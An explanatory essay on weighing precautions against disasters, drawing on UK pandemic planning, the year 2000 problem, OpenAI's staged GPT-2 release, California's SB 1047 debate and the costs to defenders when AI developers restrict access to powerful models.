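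The inquiry also found that Britain had carried out too little of what it had planned. In 2016, officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and drew 22 lessons from it. Most of the work to apply those lessons was unfinished when Covid-19 arrived, partly because the government had moved staff onto preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal.

One way to separate these two failings is to ask whether carrying out the existing plan in full would have prevented a given problem. Britain had no plan to test and trace people on the scale that Covid-19 required, and more influenza drugs would not have helped with that. But the Cygnus exercise had already shown that care homes and hospitals would struggle with a surge of patients. Finishing the work to prepare them would have helped in either an influenza pandemic or Covid-19.

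Nobody knows how many lives a better plan would have saved, because even well-prepared countries lost people to Covid-19. South Korea, which had learned from a 2015 outbreak of another coronavirus, was ready to test and trace on a large scale much sooner than Britain. This suggests that the right preparation was possible, although the two countries differed in other ways too.

Ranking a danger highly may itself have encouraged complacency, because people can easily believe that somebody has dealt with a danger that tops the list and has a thick plan. In 2019, an international index of health security ranked Britain second in the world for preparedness.

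With AI, our hospital could both prepare for the wrong event and do too little. Suppose it spends £500,000 on teaching staff to recognise fake emails, and attackers then get in through a flaw in its appointment software. Spending another £500,000 on the same training wouldn't have helped. But if the hospital had also planned to rehearse with paper records and never did, some of the damage came from doing too little. Preparing for the wrong event is probably a greater danger with cyber attacks than with pandemics, because criminals can choose whatever method a hospital has not prepared for.

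### The year 2000 problem

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, it can be hard to tell whether people prevented it or exaggerated it. The best-known example is the year 2000 problem. Programmers had often saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong when the year changed.

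People who think the repairs worked can point to failures in systems that programmers missed. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the date change, and more than 150 of them got the wrong result from a test for Down's syndrome. Countries such as Italy did much less than the United States and also had few serious problems, which some people see as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But those countries often relied less on computers, and they benefited from software that American companies had already repaired.

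A quiet New Year's Day fits both explanations, so we need evidence of what would have happened without the repairs. Suppose a hospital has 400 programs. Before repairing anything, it tests copies of them all with the clocks set forward and finds that 20 fail, two of them badly enough to endanger patients. It repairs those 20, and nothing fails on the day. The hospital can show that it prevented two serious failures. If it had instead replaced all 400 programs without testing them, it would have prevented the same two failures but wasted most of the money it spent. A response can therefore be excessive even when the danger is real.

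If nobody tested the unrepaired systems beforehand, researchers can compare similar repaired and unrepaired systems. This comparison can mislead, because people usually repair the most important or most vulnerable systems first. Researchers should also ask how much it would have cost to wait and fix each fault when it appeared. Waiting would have been reasonable for a program that prints the wrong date on a letter, but not for one that controls a patient's medicine.

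An organisation that takes precautions against AI can collect the same kind of evidence. For example, before the hospital installs a new filter for fake emails, it could measure how many its staff fall for without one. Programmers in 1999 knew the cause of the year 2000 problem, how to repair it and when it would occur, but AI risk has no date after which everyone can relax, and attackers change their methods in response to defences. So a quiet year is even weaker evidence about AI risk than a quiet New Year's Day in 2000 was about the computer date problem.

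### GPT-2 and the charge of crying wolf

The AI precaution that critics mention most often is OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to release only a small version of its new language model, GPT-2, at first. The company said it was concerned that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam. It called its decision an experiment and accepted that other researchers could reproduce the model. Newspapers shortened this to the claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release.

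OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students published their own copy of the full-sized model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. Their release allows a comparison that is mostly missing for the year 2000 problem, because it made a similar model freely available for over two months before OpenAI released its own. No obvious wave of misuse followed, so OpenAI's delay probably prevented little harm.

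The delay didn't do much harm either, since researchers waited nine months for a model that soon became obsolete. OpenAI was right about the kind of misuse to expect, as criminals now use AI for fraud, but wrong about how good a model criminals would need.

The greater harm may have been to the credibility of later warnings. When a company withholds a model today, critics can reply that OpenAI said the same about GPT-2 in 2019. This is a poor argument against Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because Mythos had already found thousands of serious software flaws, whereas OpenAI was worried mainly about what people might do with GPT-2. But the GPT-2 case does show that a developer's concern is weak evidence of danger unless the developer can also demonstrate what the model does.

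A broader criticism is that AI safety advocates keep predicting catastrophes that never come. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, said in late 2024 that people were starting to discount such predictions because companies kept releasing AI systems and the world had not ended. Around that time, an AI safety advocate asked on Twitter for examples of specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false, and received none that clearly qualified. The request reached fewer than 10,000 people, many of them sympathetic to AI safety, so the result is far from conclusive.

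Someone who wants a new model tested isn't predicting that it will cause a disaster, but critics often count calls for regulation as failed predictions. Some real predictions are also too recent to judge. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can say before 2043 that he was wrong.

Advocates of AI regulation have made mistakes that help their critics. In 2023 the Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for models trained with as few as 10^23 computing operations, although developers had already released models above that level without disaster. Warnings like this, even if honest, may make people less willing to listen to the next one.

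### Can earlier false alarms show that a growing danger is absent?

The same dispute arose over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. He objected that it singled out large models, though smaller ones could also be dangerous, and ignored where people used the models.

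Some opponents argued that safety advocates had worried about much smaller models, which had turned out to be harmless, and were now worrying about bigger ones. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answers them in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. (His essay gives the bill's threshold as 10^25 operations, a tenth of the real one, but this doesn't affect his argument.)

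Alexander imagines a doctor warning a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug might be unsafe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and at 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had claimed only that some dose would be deadly and that nobody knew which.

Suppose you think it equally likely that AI models will never cause a catastrophe and that the risk of one doubles with each generation, starting at 0.5%. Five generations then pass safely. If the danger is real, they carried risks of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%, and the chance of surviving all five was about 85%. Your belief that the danger is real should therefore fall only from 50% to 46%. But if it is real, the sixth generation carries a 16% risk, so your estimate for the next model should be about 7%, compared with 0.25% for the first, even though every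 warning so far has looked false.

Alexander accepts that this argument doesn't excuse every failed warning. It doesn't excuse someone who says before each election that the winner will become a dictator, because there is no reason to think the chance rises with every election. He also agrees that people who gave high probabilities should lose credibility faster than people who gave low ones.

His argument is right about AI's abilities, which will almost certainly keep growing. It is less convincing about net risk, because defences can grow too. A drug gets more toxic as the dose rises, but a patient can't build better defences between doses, whereas software companies can repair flaws between models. The doubling in the example is an assumption that people who expect gradual improvement would reject. So earlier false alarms show neither that the danger is absent nor that it is growing.

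Because California's governor vetoed SB 1047, nobody can check what it would have cost or prevented. Opponents predicted that it would drive developers out of the state and discourage them from publishing open-weight models, while supporters expected it to make disasters less likely. California has since adopted a lighter law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. If developers leave because of that law, that will support the opponents' prediction, but their staying would be only weak evidence of how they would have responded to the stricter bill.

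### Who pays when developers restrict access

Developers can measure some of what they lose by taking precautions. OpenAI, for instance, knows how many days of training it lost to its pauses in 2026. The harm to people who can't use a restricted model is much harder to measure. They might include a software company that wants to find flaws in its own products, or a hospital in a country where a developer offers no access. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of this harm, so its size is largely guesswork.

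Suppose, for example, that a company sells appointment software with 100 flaws. A new AI model would help it find and fix 80 of them, while the models already on sale would help it find only 50. Attackers have a 0.5% chance of exploiting each remaining flaw over the next six months, or 2% if they also have the new model.

| Who can use the new model | Flaws left | Chance of at least one successful attack |
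|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 | 33% |
| Neither the company nor attackers | 50 | 22% |
| The company but not attackers | 20 | 10% |

In this example, restricting the model lowers the risk even if the company can't use it. But excluding the company still more than doubles the risk compared with the best case, and much of that added risk falls on its hospital customers. They may never find out, because an attack through a flaw that a better model would have found looks like any other attack.

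Project Glasswing reasonably started with some of the largest technology companies, but small suppliers of hospital software often have the weakest security and the least chance of early access. They can use open-weight models instead, as Hugging Face did in July, but would then be several months behind.

To show how refusals and delays affect defenders, developers could publish how many apply for access, how many are refused and how long the rest wait, broken down by country and size of organisation. They could also ask admitted defenders to report which flaws they find and whether attackers used any of them while the application was pending. If attackers often did, the delay is doing real harm and developers should admit defenders faster, but if they almost never did, a wait of a few months does defenders little harm.
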